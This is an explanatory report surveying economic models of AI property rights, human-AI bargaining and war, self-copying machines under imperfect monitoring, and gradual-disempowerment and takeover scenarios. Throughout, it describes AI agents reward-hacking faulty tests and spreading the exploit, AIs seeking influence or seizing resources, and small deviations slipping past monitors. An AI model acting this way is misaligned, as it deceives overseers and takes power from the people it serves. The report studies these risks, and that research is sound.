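Salib and Goldstein argue that people should give AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damage, because trade would then be worth more to both sides than fighting. Their argument doesn't require AIs to be conscious, only to respond to incentives. Without such rights, they think, each side faces these payoffs:

| | The other side attacks | The other side is peaceful |
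|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Stay peaceful | 0 | 3,000 |

Humans and AIs each get a higher payoff from attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000, although each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. A simple promise of peace would not help, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to punish the winner. The paper argues that a law against switching AIs off would not help much either, because people would lose something each time they obeyed it, and AIs would expect them to repeal it.

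Small contracts are easier to enforce. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing power, and a court could step in if either side broke the agreement. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each such trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got from a surprise attack, and both can keep trading.

This calculation leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is true only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade, or about a quarter per year with one trade a day. If each trade is worth 1% less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth about 300, so the total never reaches 5,000. An AI that could invest seized resources at the growth rates in Hanson's model might discount the future faster than a quarter per year,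 although the gains from trade could grow too.

Even in Salib and Goldstein's favourable case, each side does better by staying peaceful only if the other side does too. A side that expects an attack still does better to attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant the rights early, partly to signal that people intend to cooperate.

Salib and Goldstein's argument also depends on people having something to sell. It relies largely on comparative advantage, which protects people only while AI time is scarce (see the section on wages). People could also sell land and minerals, but only until they ran out of things that AIs wanted. Salib and Goldstein agree that AI rights would stop protecting people if human work became worthless to AIs.

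Wealth can make an AI more peaceful even as it makes it stronger. As an illustration, suppose that the winner of a conflict takes everything, and count all gains and losses as shares of total resources. Seizure pays an AI if

chance of winning − cost of fighting > share already gained by trade.

Suppose an AI holds half of all resources and has an 80% chance of winning the rest by force, but would use up a tenth of the total in the fight. Its expected share from attacking is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, which is more than the 0.5 it already has, so it attacks. A stronger AI with a 95% chance of winning would expect 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85. If it already holds 90% of all resources, it does better to leave people the remaining 10%.

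The second AI is peaceful because it already has, through trade, most of what it could win by fighting. This peace is fragile. If better weapons lowered the cost of fighting from 0.10 to 0.04, seizure would be worth 0.91, slightly more than the 0.90 the AI already has. In the first case, people might prevent a fight by giving up resources until the AI had 70%, but only if they could trust the agreement to last.

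*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) is more optimistic about an AI too strong for people to punish. If people can move to a rival AI's territory, each AI has a reason to take less. If they cannot, a patient AI still leaves them enough to keep producing, as a sensible dictator taxes farmers without taking their seed. If the AI has no long-term stake in people, they can threaten to produce only what they need to survive. The AI then has to pay in advance for anything more, because it cannot steal goods that do not exist yet. In Thompson's model, the worst outcome requires an AI that cares only about the short term and that people can neither punish nor escape.

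All of this assumes that the AI wants what people produce. In Thompson's example, an AI that makes paperclips needs zinc, and humans own the zinc. If the AI can run the mine itself, the miners gain nothing by threatening to stop work. The AI's patience gives it no reason to keep them, and the land would still be worth taking. Thompson's result therefore applies best to the period before machines can replace people, when AIs have more reason to trade anyway.

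### What if power shifts quickly?

Wars destroy things that both sides want, so there is usually a deal that both would prefer to fighting. If a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gave each of them more than that. In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein (2025) applies this reasoning to human-level AI and asks why the two sides might still fail to agree.

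Humans and AIs might misjudge each other's strength. Governments can count another country's tanks, but they have trouble measuring what an AI can do, and AIs may analyse the same information differently from people. More seriously, an agreement may not survive a change in power. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of war, including preventive wars and conflicts over things that affect future bargaining power. AI property rights clearly affect future bargaining power, since wealth can buy chips, influence and weapons.

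Suppose people could shut down a group of powerful AIs this year with a 60% chance of success, but doing so would use up a tenth of all resources. Acting now would leave them with an expected 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 of all resources. In three years their chance of success will be only 5%, so they could expect to lose more by fighting than they would gain. The AIs could promise, perhaps sincerely, to leave people half of everything permanently, but in three years people will have no way to enforce that promise. People who foresee this have a reason to act now, which gives AIs that expect them to act a reason to strike first.

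Slower change makes an agreement easier to keep. If the balance of power moved by a percentage point a year, neither side would gain much by fighting now to avoid a slightly worse deal next year, and each could check whether the other was keeping its word. Goldstein therefore suggests better measurement of AI capabilities and a cap on how fast they increase.

Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight or to keep their activities private. They would also bar AIs from investing in weapons or political influence, and would base penalties on how much a violation helped an AI escape control. They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs much more than people.

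These rules conflict with how a self-replicating economy grows. It grows mainly by adding AI workers and making them more capable, so people themselves would have to approve the copying and improvement. A country or company that approved more of both would grow faster than its rivals. Humans would also have to enforce the rules, which becomes harder as AIs gain wealth.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, adds that even a lasting peace could leave people worse off than they were before AI. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if negotiations failed. If people had 100 units of resources before AI and would keep only 30 after failed negotiations, they might rationally accept 40, losing most of what they had without any violence or broken agreements.

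Mohseni also calculates how much leverage people need. If AI makes the resources people hold ten times as productive, people need only a tenth of all resources to live as well as before. An AI that cares nothing for them will leave them that much only if doing without them would reduce its output by more than a tenth. Once it needs no human help, people have to be able to destroy more than a tenth of what it could produce. A threat to destroy a fixed number of chip plants therefore becomes less effective as the AI builds more plants.

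Without that leverage, people stay as well off as before only if the AI values their welfare for its own sake. How much it must value them depends on its other goals. An AI that soon had all it wanted could easily spare a tenth of its resources. In Mohseni's model, if extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI as it grows more capable, even a slight preference for its own goals eventually leads it to take people's share.

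## Would markets keep machines producing for people?

People could lose their share of output even if no AI bargained with them, attacked them or wanted to own anything. This could happen if some machines spent slightly too much of their output on copying themselves. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models this problem and finds that market prices fail to prevent it unless buyers can tell exactly what each machine's software will do. Machines that copy themselves too much leave their owners with fewer goods to sell, so buyers who can identify these machines should pay less for them, and firms should stop using them.

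### An economy of self-copying machines

Production in the model needs hardware and electricity. The electricity supply is fixed because natural resources are limited. Output can become either consumption goods or new hardware, and hardware lasts only one round of production.

A machine is a unit of hardware plus the software that runs it. The software sets a number, h, and turns the first h units of the machine's output into new machines with the same software and the rest into consumption goods. People cannot rewrite the software, but they decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can unplug any machine. The ideal machine has h = 1, so it makes one replacement for itself and then produces only for people.

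The table shows an illustrative economy with 100 units of electricity, in which H machines produce a total of 400H / (H + 100).

| | Machines | Electricity per machine | Total output | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best outcome for people | 100 | 1 | 200 | 100 |
| Machines make only machines | 300 | 1/3 | 300 | 0 |

Total output is 50% higher in the bottom row, but all of it goes into replacing the machines.

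Which row the economy ends up in depends on prices. In a competitive equilibrium, nobody is big enough to influence prices, every firm maximizes its profit at those prices, and supply equals demand in every market. Ely and Szentes call an equilibrium evolutionarily stable if a few machines with slightly different software cannot multiply faster than the rest. The idea comes from biology, where a population is stable if no mutant can spread through it.

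If buyers can read the software perfectly, each type of machine can have its own price, and the best outcome for people can be stable. Suppose nobody will pay for a machine with h above 1. In the example, a unit of electricity costs as much as a unit of consumption goods. With one unit of electricity, a variant with h = 1.5 makes 1.5 copies, which are worthless, and half a unit of goods. Even if the machine was free, its owner loses half a unit by running it, so a sensible owner leaves it unplugged and the variant dies out.

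Transparency makes this protection possible but doesn't guarantee it. If buyers paid full price for every machine, the variant's owner would earn 1.5 from the copies and 0.5 from the goods, the same total as the owner of an ideal machine. No firm would have reason to unplug the variant, and its numbers would grow by 50% per generation. The protection therefore depends on buyers expecting other buyers to refuse such machines.

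If buyers know nothing about the software, all machines sell for the same price and get the same electricity. Any variant that makes more than one copy of itself then spreads. The only stable equilibrium leaves nothing for people. It is stable because each machine gets just enough electricity to make one copy, so no variant can make more.

### Why good monitoring is not enough

In practice, buyers would know something about a machine from its past performance. Ely and Szentes model this by giving buyers a noisy measure of how many copies the machine made. Unlike perfect knowledge, a measure with any error, however small, leaves zero human consumption as the only stable equilibrium.

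Suppose that readings are wrong by at most 10%, and that the likelihood of an error falls in a straight line to zero at that limit. An ideal machine, which makes one copy, then gives a reading between 0.9 and 1.1. A reading above 1.1 proves that something is wrong, and buyers can destroy every copy that the machine made. A variant that makes a fraction d more copies than it should grows each generation by the factor

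(1 + d) × (1 − chance of detection),

where the chance of detection is d² / (2 × 0.1²).

| Extra copies | Chance of detection | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | −8.1% |
| 2% | 2% | about 0 |
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | +0.1% |

Small deviations spread, although large ones die out. Making the deviation d ten times smaller cuts its reproductive advantage to a tenth but its chance of detection to a hundredth, so the penalty for a small enough deviation is always negligible compared with the advantage.

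Better monitoring does slow the process greatly. Cutting the maximum error from 10% to 1% reduces the fastest-growing variant's gain from about 0.5% to 0.005% per generation. The theorem describes where the economy can settle but doesn't cover how long that takes.

The proof also works only if the likelihood of an error falls smoothly to zero. If all errors up to 10% were equally likely, buyers would detect a variant with 1% extra copies 5% of the time, and it would die out. But measurement errors rarely have such a sharp limit, so this exception offers little reassurance.

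### How long would it take?

Suppose that one machine in a million is a variant that multiplies 1% faster per generation than the rest. The variants equal the rest in number after

ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.01) ≈ 1,390 generations.

| Length of a generation | Time until the variants equal the rest |
|---|---|
| One year | 1,390 years |
| One month | 116 years |
| One day | 3.8 years |
| One hour | 58 days |

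The variant's initial share matters much less than its advantage. An initial share of one in a thousand halves the time, while a 10% advantage cuts it to about 145 generations.

Binder's estimates suggest that an automated industrial economy would double roughly once a year. If each generation of physical machines also took about a year, people would have centuries to notice that consumption was falling short. Software can copy itself within minutes, so the danger is far more urgent with software. But software can spread that quickly only by displacing other software on existing chips, and the owners of those chips normally decide what to run on them.

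### Who decides which machines multiply?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made a more general evolutionary argument in 2023. Natural selection occurs whenever individuals vary, pass on their traits and differ in how many descendants they leave. Hendrycks argued that AI systems in a competitive market will meet all three conditions. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, he expected it to produce selfish AIs.

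Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that dogs meet the same three conditions, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because breeders did not let aggressive dogs reproduce. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and companies still decide which AI systems to develop and release. They also have reasons to get rid of dangerous ones. Competition does not necessarily make products less safe. Flying became safer while airlines competed for passengers, partly because accidents ruined reputations and partly because governments regulated the industry.

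Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has far more uses and its developers understand it less well. They also say that controlling how AIs reproduce does not guarantee safety, since an army could deliberately breed lethal ones. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs that reproduced without human supervision could become selfish and very dangerous.

Ely and Szentes's model is a difficult case for this reply. People in the model choose which machines to buy and which to power, much as breeders choose dogs, but harmful variants spread anyway because buyers reject only machines that are certainly faulty. Dog breeders act on weaker evidence, such as a puppy's growl.

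Stricter selection would solve the problem in the example. If an inspector scrapped every machine with a reading above 1.08, this would remove 2% of the ideal machines, 4.5% of the variants that make 1% extra copies, and 2.2% of those that make 0.1% extra. Both variants would then multiply more slowly than the ideal machines. No individual buyer would be this strict, because a machine with a reading of 1.09 is almost certainly fine, and its copies would sell at full price even if it weren't. A regulator could require this strictness, but the model doesn't include one.

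A real regulator would first need to know when such rules were necessary. Rana and Singh (2026) call for a measurable test of whether an AI system can evolve in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. Inspection also works only if it detects the behaviour that matters. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people can test complex AI systems only by watching how they behave, and will therefore miss rare but catastrophic failures.

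The assumption that nobody can write new software is at least as important, because the catastrophe would not last without it. When machines make only machines, electricity is free and consumption goods are unobtainable. Anyone who could build a machine with h = 1, and recognise it, could run it on as much electricity as they liked. In the example, it would produce nearly three units of goods for every copy of itself.

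The model also needs small flaws to pass from one generation of machines to the next. Today, developers train an AI system, run many identical copies of it and later replace it with a new one. They also borrow ideas from competitors and make large changes at once. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection has much less effect under these conditions, because it works best on small changes that individuals inherit from a few parents. Their argument would be weaker if AIs trained their own successors and nobody examined the results closely.

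In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry still considers uncontrolled evolution a more distant prospect than Müller and colleagues do. The experiments show that the systems can make copies, but to evolve on their own, the copies would also have to survive people's attempts to delete them and differ in ways that their descendants inherited.

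*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), an early response to Ely and Szentes, suggested that rising costs would make it harder for machines powerful enough to change the world to keep reproducing. That would stop a harmful variant only if costs rose faster for it than for its competitors, because it needs only to multiply faster than they do. The post also suggested that owners could use contracts to give machines better incentives, but the software in Ely and Szentes's model follows a fixed rule, so no payment can change what it does.

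### What if AIs respond to incentives?

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models AI agents that do respond to prices. Each agent divides a stock of computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task. It values its firm's profit, but it also values its score on the unauthorised task, which could be, for example, passing a test without solving the problem the test was meant to measure. The paper cites a 2025 version of Ely and Szentes's paper.

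Prices restrain these agents. When they divert computing capacity, firms have less useful AI work for employees to complement, so they want fewer employees and wages fall. Lower wages then make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to do more of it. Workers therefore bear part of the cost of this restraint.

The restraint weakens if diversion also makes an economy-wide disaster more likely. A 20% chance of losing half of all output reduces the expected profit from useful work by 10%, but leaves the score on the unauthorised task unchanged. The agents then divert more, which makes a disaster even more likely. The same economy can therefore have two equilibria, one with little diversion and one with a lot. Extra checking by all firms is partly self-defeating because it raises wages and makes useful AI work less profitable. A small, coordinated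 shift of spending from computing capacity to checking can still make people better off.

Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values and found a single equilibrium with relatively little diversion. This is very weak evidence, since nobody has measured how much AI agents value profit relative to other goals. The model also keeps those goals fixed. If agents that cared slightly less about profit left more copies, selection would gradually remove the concern for profit that price discipline depends on.

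People could also reward AIs directly. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), serving people costs an AI c copies of itself, and people can give it rewards worth B copies. In normal times, AIs that serve people multiply faster than those that don't if

r × B > c,

where r measures how well people direct the rewards. It is 1 if only AIs that serve people get them and 0 if all AIs benefit equally. If the reward is worth twice the cost, r has to be above 0.5. Disasters can help too. If AIs cannot recover without people, and people rescue only those that served them, a lineage that never serves people dies out in the first disaster.

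In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) asks whether AIs free of all human control could make one another keep serving people. In the model, AI farmers grow either barley or hops, trade to make beer, and divide the beer between giving it to people and expanding their own farms. A farmer that gives people half its beer has half as much to invest as one that keeps everything, so sharing tends to disappear. Farmers can counter this by refusing to trade with those that do not share.

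When language models played the farmers, simple generosity disappeared quickly. Refusing to trade with selfish farmers preserved sharing for longer, but sharing eventually collapsed. Strict enforcers do badly once they are in the minority, because they keep giving beer away and have few partners left. The most successful farmers shared, and refused to trade with selfish farmers, only while enough of the population did the same. This rule kept more beer going to people for longer than the alternatives did. However, all the farmers could read one another's rules before trading, and Ely and Szentes's buyers lack that kind of transparency.

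### What if nobody checks the work?

Resources can leak away from people without any reproduction or selection. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the cause is that firms deploy more AI agents than people can supervise. The size of the leak is

(1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L,

where L is the amount of work that agents do, s is the share of it that people can verify, and τ measures how closely the agents follow people's intentions, from 0 to 1.

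Suppose agents do 100 units of work, people can check 60 of them, and τ is 0.9. The leak is 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 4 units. If agents do ten times as much work and people can still check only 60 units, the leak rises to 94 units, more than twenty times as much, even though the agents are just as reliable. To keep the leak at a constant share of the agents' work, people would need to check ten times as much.

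The model subtracts the leak, human consumption and wear from output, and whatever remains becomes new capital, so the leak leaves less for people to consume or invest. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls the product of such work "counterfeit utility", because it looks valuable until the damage appears. For example, a program could pass every test and still contain a serious security flaw.

Using AI to check AI saves human time, but if both systems learned from the same data, the checker will tend to miss the other system's errors. People would then believe that more of the work was safe while the agents' goals drifted further from what people intended.

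The equation is more useful for explaining the problem than for estimating its size. It counts every unit of unchecked, misaligned work as a full unit of lost output, though some of that work would be useless and some would do much greater damage. It also gives no measured value for τ. Unlike the variants in Ely and Szentes's model, the leak shrinks if firms use fewer agents, but firms have little reason to do so while others bear most of the harm.

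### Does bad behaviour spread between AI agents?

Evolutionary models require that harmful traits can pass from one AI to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether cheating spreads this way. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. They could either report the fault or break their instructions by writing code to fool the test.

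In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. In the first round after the cheat appeared, 11% of the other agents cheated. Three rounds later, 30% did, or 12% if honest agents posted warnings.

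Rejecting the cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet about a third of the agents who then saw them cheated too. Destroying a variant's copies ends that line in Ely and Szentes's model, but agents can still learn how to cheat from rejected work in a shared record.

A DeepMind experiment suggests that cheating can start among AI agents without anyone planting it. According to Import AI (2026), one of 100 agents working on a set of open problems found a way to exploit the scoring system. The exploit spread through a shared library and later through messages, and initially reluctant agents adopted it under competitive pressure. Other agents reported the cheating unprompted.

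These experiments are good evidence that AI agents copy bad behaviour from one another, but they fall far short of demonstrating natural selection. The agents in Vaid's experiments had fixed weights, so they passed nothing on to later models. Cheating got a program accepted, but it did not lead to more copies of the cheating agent or give it more computing power.

The habit also faded quickly when the context changed. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

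AI models also differed greatly in honesty. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat that the test accepted in 84 cases, and it reported the faulty test every time. Buyers could easily detect a difference this large and choose the more honest model. But the variants that spread in Ely and Szentes's economic model differ far less from the ideal. An AI model that cheated once in 10,000 cases would have more than a 99% chance of getting through the same 84 cases without cheating.

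## How could competition among many AIs end human control?

People who no longer work and own only a small share of capital could still govern. Parliaments could pass laws for AI-run companies, police could enforce those laws, and voters could replace a government that failed to control the companies. Economic competition would end in a takeover only if losing economic importance also caused people to lose political control.

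### One ruler or many

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses "singleton" for a power with no rivals left, which could be an AI, a world government or a tightly bound alliance. What happens to people then depends on what the singleton wants. Nobody could stop one that cared nothing for people, but one that cared even slightly could set aside a continent for them without fear that a competitor would overtake it.

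A multipolar outcome is more likely if AI projects trade their improvements. In that outcome, competition limits what each AI can afford to do. Bostrom argued that copying would drive AI incomes towards subsistence, just as it drives down wages in Hanson's model. An AI that earns $1 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run has no money left to help people, even if that is one of its goals.

Subsistence incomes for AIs would not by themselves make people poor, because customers would get cheaper goods and the owners of whatever is still scarce, such as land, would collect higher rents. People could do very well if they were those owners. In Bostrom's bleakest version, the economy is full of technical marvels but contains nobody who can enjoy them, because competition has eliminated everything that did not help a competitor survive. A multipolar outcome might also be temporary, since a singleton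 would form if one competitor pulled ahead or all of them signed a binding treaty.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI seizing it. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems cannot run without people, so whoever is in charge has to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. The paper suggests that the second reason may matter more, although it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

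In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies supply coffee because millions of people want it and have earned the money to buy it. If machines did the work, most of that money would go elsewhere, and companies would produce for whoever received it.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that depended on skilled workers and willing recruits had good reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs guards, and guards can refuse to fire on a crowd. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's strategic futures team, makes a similar argument in *These Parchment Barriers*, citing the philosopher David Hume's observation that rulers have only public opinion to support them. A state that taxed data centres and used autonomous machines as police would need much less public support. It could also use AI surveillance to stop protests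 before they started.

Culture depends on people because ideas need someone to believe them and pass them on. An ideology that ruined its followers usually died out with them or lost to less harmful rivals. If AIs wrote, recommended and read most of what circulated, a harmful idea could keep spreading even if it no longer benefited any human who believed it. This is the most speculative part of the argument, since nobody has a good way to measure how well a culture serves people.

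Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay prosperous but gradually lose influence over the economy and the state. In the absolute case, they cannot reliably get food or land, because AIs outbid them or because nobody maintains the supply chains people need.

### Are oil states a fair test?

No state has yet replaced its people with AI, but some have relied on their people less than others. Kulveit and colleagues, like *The Intelligence Curse*, point to rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or other resources. A government that needs less of its citizens' money becomes less answerable to them, and it can use its income to keep the army and powerful families loyal.

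The Gulf monarchies fit this description. Their citizens pay little or no tax on wages and have little say in who governs. But they receive generous public services, and many have comfortable government jobs. The Gulf is therefore better evidence for the claim that people lose political influence than for the claim that they become poor.

Norway is the best-known counterexample. It was already a long-established democracy when it found its first large oil field in 1969, and it has remained one. The government puts its oil income into a public investment fund and spends only a small part of the fund each year. Botswana has held regular elections since independence in 1966, despite depending heavily on diamonds.

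Wider comparisons are inconclusive. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases back to 1800, and found no sign that resource wealth made them more authoritarian.

Norway's experience is encouraging for countries that are already democracies, because it suggests that strong institutions can survive an oil windfall. However, Norway's government still needs its people, because ordinary taxes pay for most public spending and Norwegians staff the ministries, the courts and the army. Oil replaced some of the tax revenue but almost none of the work. AI could replace both at once, which no country has experienced.

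Democracies also spend heavily on retired people, who do little paid work and no military service but vote. Votes can therefore protect people whose labour the state does not need. This protection still depends on officials who count the votes honestly and soldiers who accept the result. Most of them have parents and expect to grow old themselves, so they have a personal reason to protect retired people.

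### How one weakness spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between companies, the state and public opinion can do harm as well as protect people. The state could tax and regulate companies that stopped serving people, and the press and public opinion could push back if the state neglected them. But companies can also influence the state and the public. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence both the law and attitudes to smoking. A company that had replaced its staff with AI would have more money to spend on politics and a stronger interest in keeping regulation weak.

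If wages disappear, the government could pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on the state when it no longer depended on their taxes. The government could withhold their income, and they could no longer put pressure on it by withholding taxes. Giving people capital would reduce this dependence but not end it, because they would still need the state to enforce their ownership.

Humans could lose control without anyone plotting it, through decisions that can each be sensible for whoever makes them. Companies adopt AI to make money, governments adopt it to keep up with other governments, and individuals use it because it is patient and convenient.

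### A slow ending and a sudden one

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) described a similar decline six years earlier. It starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals that people can measure quickly. An AI can learn by trial and error how to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, but success at helping her work out whether she should is much harder to measure. For the same reason, it is easier to train an AI to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and to increase someone's wealth on paper than her real control over resources.

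As AI gets better at measurable goals, the measures become misleading. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces cut complaints by suppressing them. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, but advisers trick them into thinking their money is changing the world. People correct these problems for a while, but eventually the system becomes so complicated that they need AI to correct it, and that AI also pursues a measurable goal. Christiano expects people to get richer for some time, so informed observers could honestly disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

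The sudden ending involves AIs that seek influence for its own sake. Such an AI does well in training because good scores help it gain influence, so developers may select it without realising what it seeks. It stays useful and well behaved until society depends on so many automated systems that it could not recover if they failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could then set off a chain of failures. Humans could also lose control quietly, as when a general gives an order and finds that the machines ignore it. If people promptly fix every small failure, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them enough to act.

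Christiano's recent warnings focus on the faster danger. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), which reproduces three of Christiano's lectures, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) centres on competition. In its main story, companies buy software that manages staff better than human managers do. The companies that automate most make deals fastest and begin to trade mainly with one another. They grow into a "production web", a self-contained AI economy like the one in *TASRA*, which Critch later co-wrote.

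People get cheap and plentiful goods, which makes the web hard to challenge in court, because competition cases mostly depend on whether consumers are better off. The companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose track of what the companies are doing. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies are well defended and people cannot live without them. The web then gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

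Critch retells the story with the events in a different order. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to avoid being left behind, and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules then attract the companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. The ending stays the same because competition rewards whoever takes the next step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going even if one person wanders off. Shutting down one company or correcting one AI would therefore not be enough to change the outcome.

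### Which accounts need misaligned AI?

An AI is misaligned if it pursues something other than what the people it works for intend. The accounts differ on whether people can lose control without misaligned AI.

| Account | Does it need misaligned AI? |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's multipolar outcome | No. Competition punishes generosity whatever the AIs want |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No. AIs can follow instructions while institutions stop needing people |
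| Christiano's slow ending | Yes. AIs pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want |
| Christiano's sudden ending | Yes. AIs seek influence for themselves |
| Critch's production web | Not for the loss of control, but probably for extinction |

Critch blames competitive pressure, but the story as told does contain misaligned AI. The companies in it have opaque objectives left over from training, and they destroy things their own shareholders need to survive. An AI loyal to those shareholders would not let them suffocate.

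A milder loss of control could happen even if the AIs are loyal. Suppose every company has an AI chief executive that consults the board once a week. One company drops these meetings and starts winning contracts because it can decide faster. The other boards then tell their AIs to stop consulting them too. The AIs warn that they will serve shareholders less well without the meetings, but the boards accept this because they would otherwise lose contracts. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but no board can bring that about alone.

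This partly answers the objection that aligned AIs would warn people and represent their interests, since a warning helps only people who can act on it. But loyal AIs could also negotiate for their owners, perhaps much faster and more reliably than people can, and all the boards would gain from an agreement to keep the meetings. So the objection is strong if AIs turn out to be good at making and enforcing agreements.

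Human extinction is much harder to explain if AIs are loyal. Competition forces companies to invest efficiently, but it doesn't determine how they ultimately use the proceeds. If the world economy grew a thousandfold, everything people consume today would amount to less than 0.1% of output, so a rival that avoided this expense would gain very little.

AIs are unlikely to be perfectly loyal. If each AI designs its successor and passes on 99.9% of what its owners wanted, only 37% will be left after a thousand successions, unless somebody corrects the errors. Even loyal AIs represent only the people who own or employ them, so a company's AI could serve its shareholders by lobbying against everyone else.

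### Could voters and governments stop it?

People can foresee much of this, and many already dislike it. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community and only 14% were comfortable with one nearby.

Governments can act on such feelings, but a country that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. How far it falls behind depends on how much human control slows growth. Suppose that other economies grow by 20% a year. If keeping people in charge lowers a country's growth by one percentage point, its economy will be about 15% smaller than theirs after twenty years, assuming they all started out equal. Many voters would accept that. If it lowers growth by ten percentage points, the country's economy will be about a sixth the size of theirs, and the country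 may be unable to defend itself. An international agreement would remove most of this pressure if countries could check whether others were complying.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that accounts of gradual decline treat society too superficially and underestimate collective action and conflict. These accounts assume that AI progress continues without interruption, and they include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it. In real societies, people organise, strike, panic and fight. They also respond to what they expect to happen. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, and the expectation of superintelligence could likewise cause a social upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before any superintelligence exists.

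The criticism is a good reason to doubt any smooth path from today's economy to human irrelevance, but a weaker reason for optimism. Kulveit and colleagues argue that disempowerment is possible, not that it is inevitable, and they discuss ways to resist it. Conflict can also speed up a technology. One of Jedlička's own examples is the Manhattan Project, whose success led governments to spend much more on military science. In Christiano's sudden ending, humans are most likely to lose control during a war or another crisis.

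### Would there be time to turn back?

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people could run out of chances to reverse even a slow decline. Once they have delegated most work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way to get it done. The AIs are also collectively powerful enough to prevent a reversal, and nearly everyone who does anything in the world, counting the AIs, would oppose one.

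The decline might also be less gradual than AI progress. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models how AIs and people form companies. It distinguishes competence, which is how well a worker does particular tasks, from coordination, which is how well workers combine their efforts as a company grows.

A team can be much more competent than any of its members. In one example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, while a writer scores the reverse. A weak skill limits the whole product, so competence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is 1.8 for either person alone. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 on each skill and so has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 3 on both skills would be more competent than either person alone but less competent than the team.

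Companies do not grow without limit because people have little attention to spare, lose information when they hand work over and have careers of their own to think about. In the example, output per worker is highest when the number of workers is

1.75 / (1 − c) − 1,

where c is the company's average coordination score.

| Coordination score | Best company size |
|---|---|
| 0.75 (coders and writers) | 6 |
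| 0.90 | 16 or 17 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

More competent AI raises output at every company size but doesn't change which size is best. Companies then mix people and AIs, and AIs take over one role after another. If AIs instead get better at coordinating, then once their coordination score passes 1, a larger company always produces more per worker, so a giant company staffed by AIs can drive human companies out of a market. Employment could fall suddenly even if the AIs had improved gradually.

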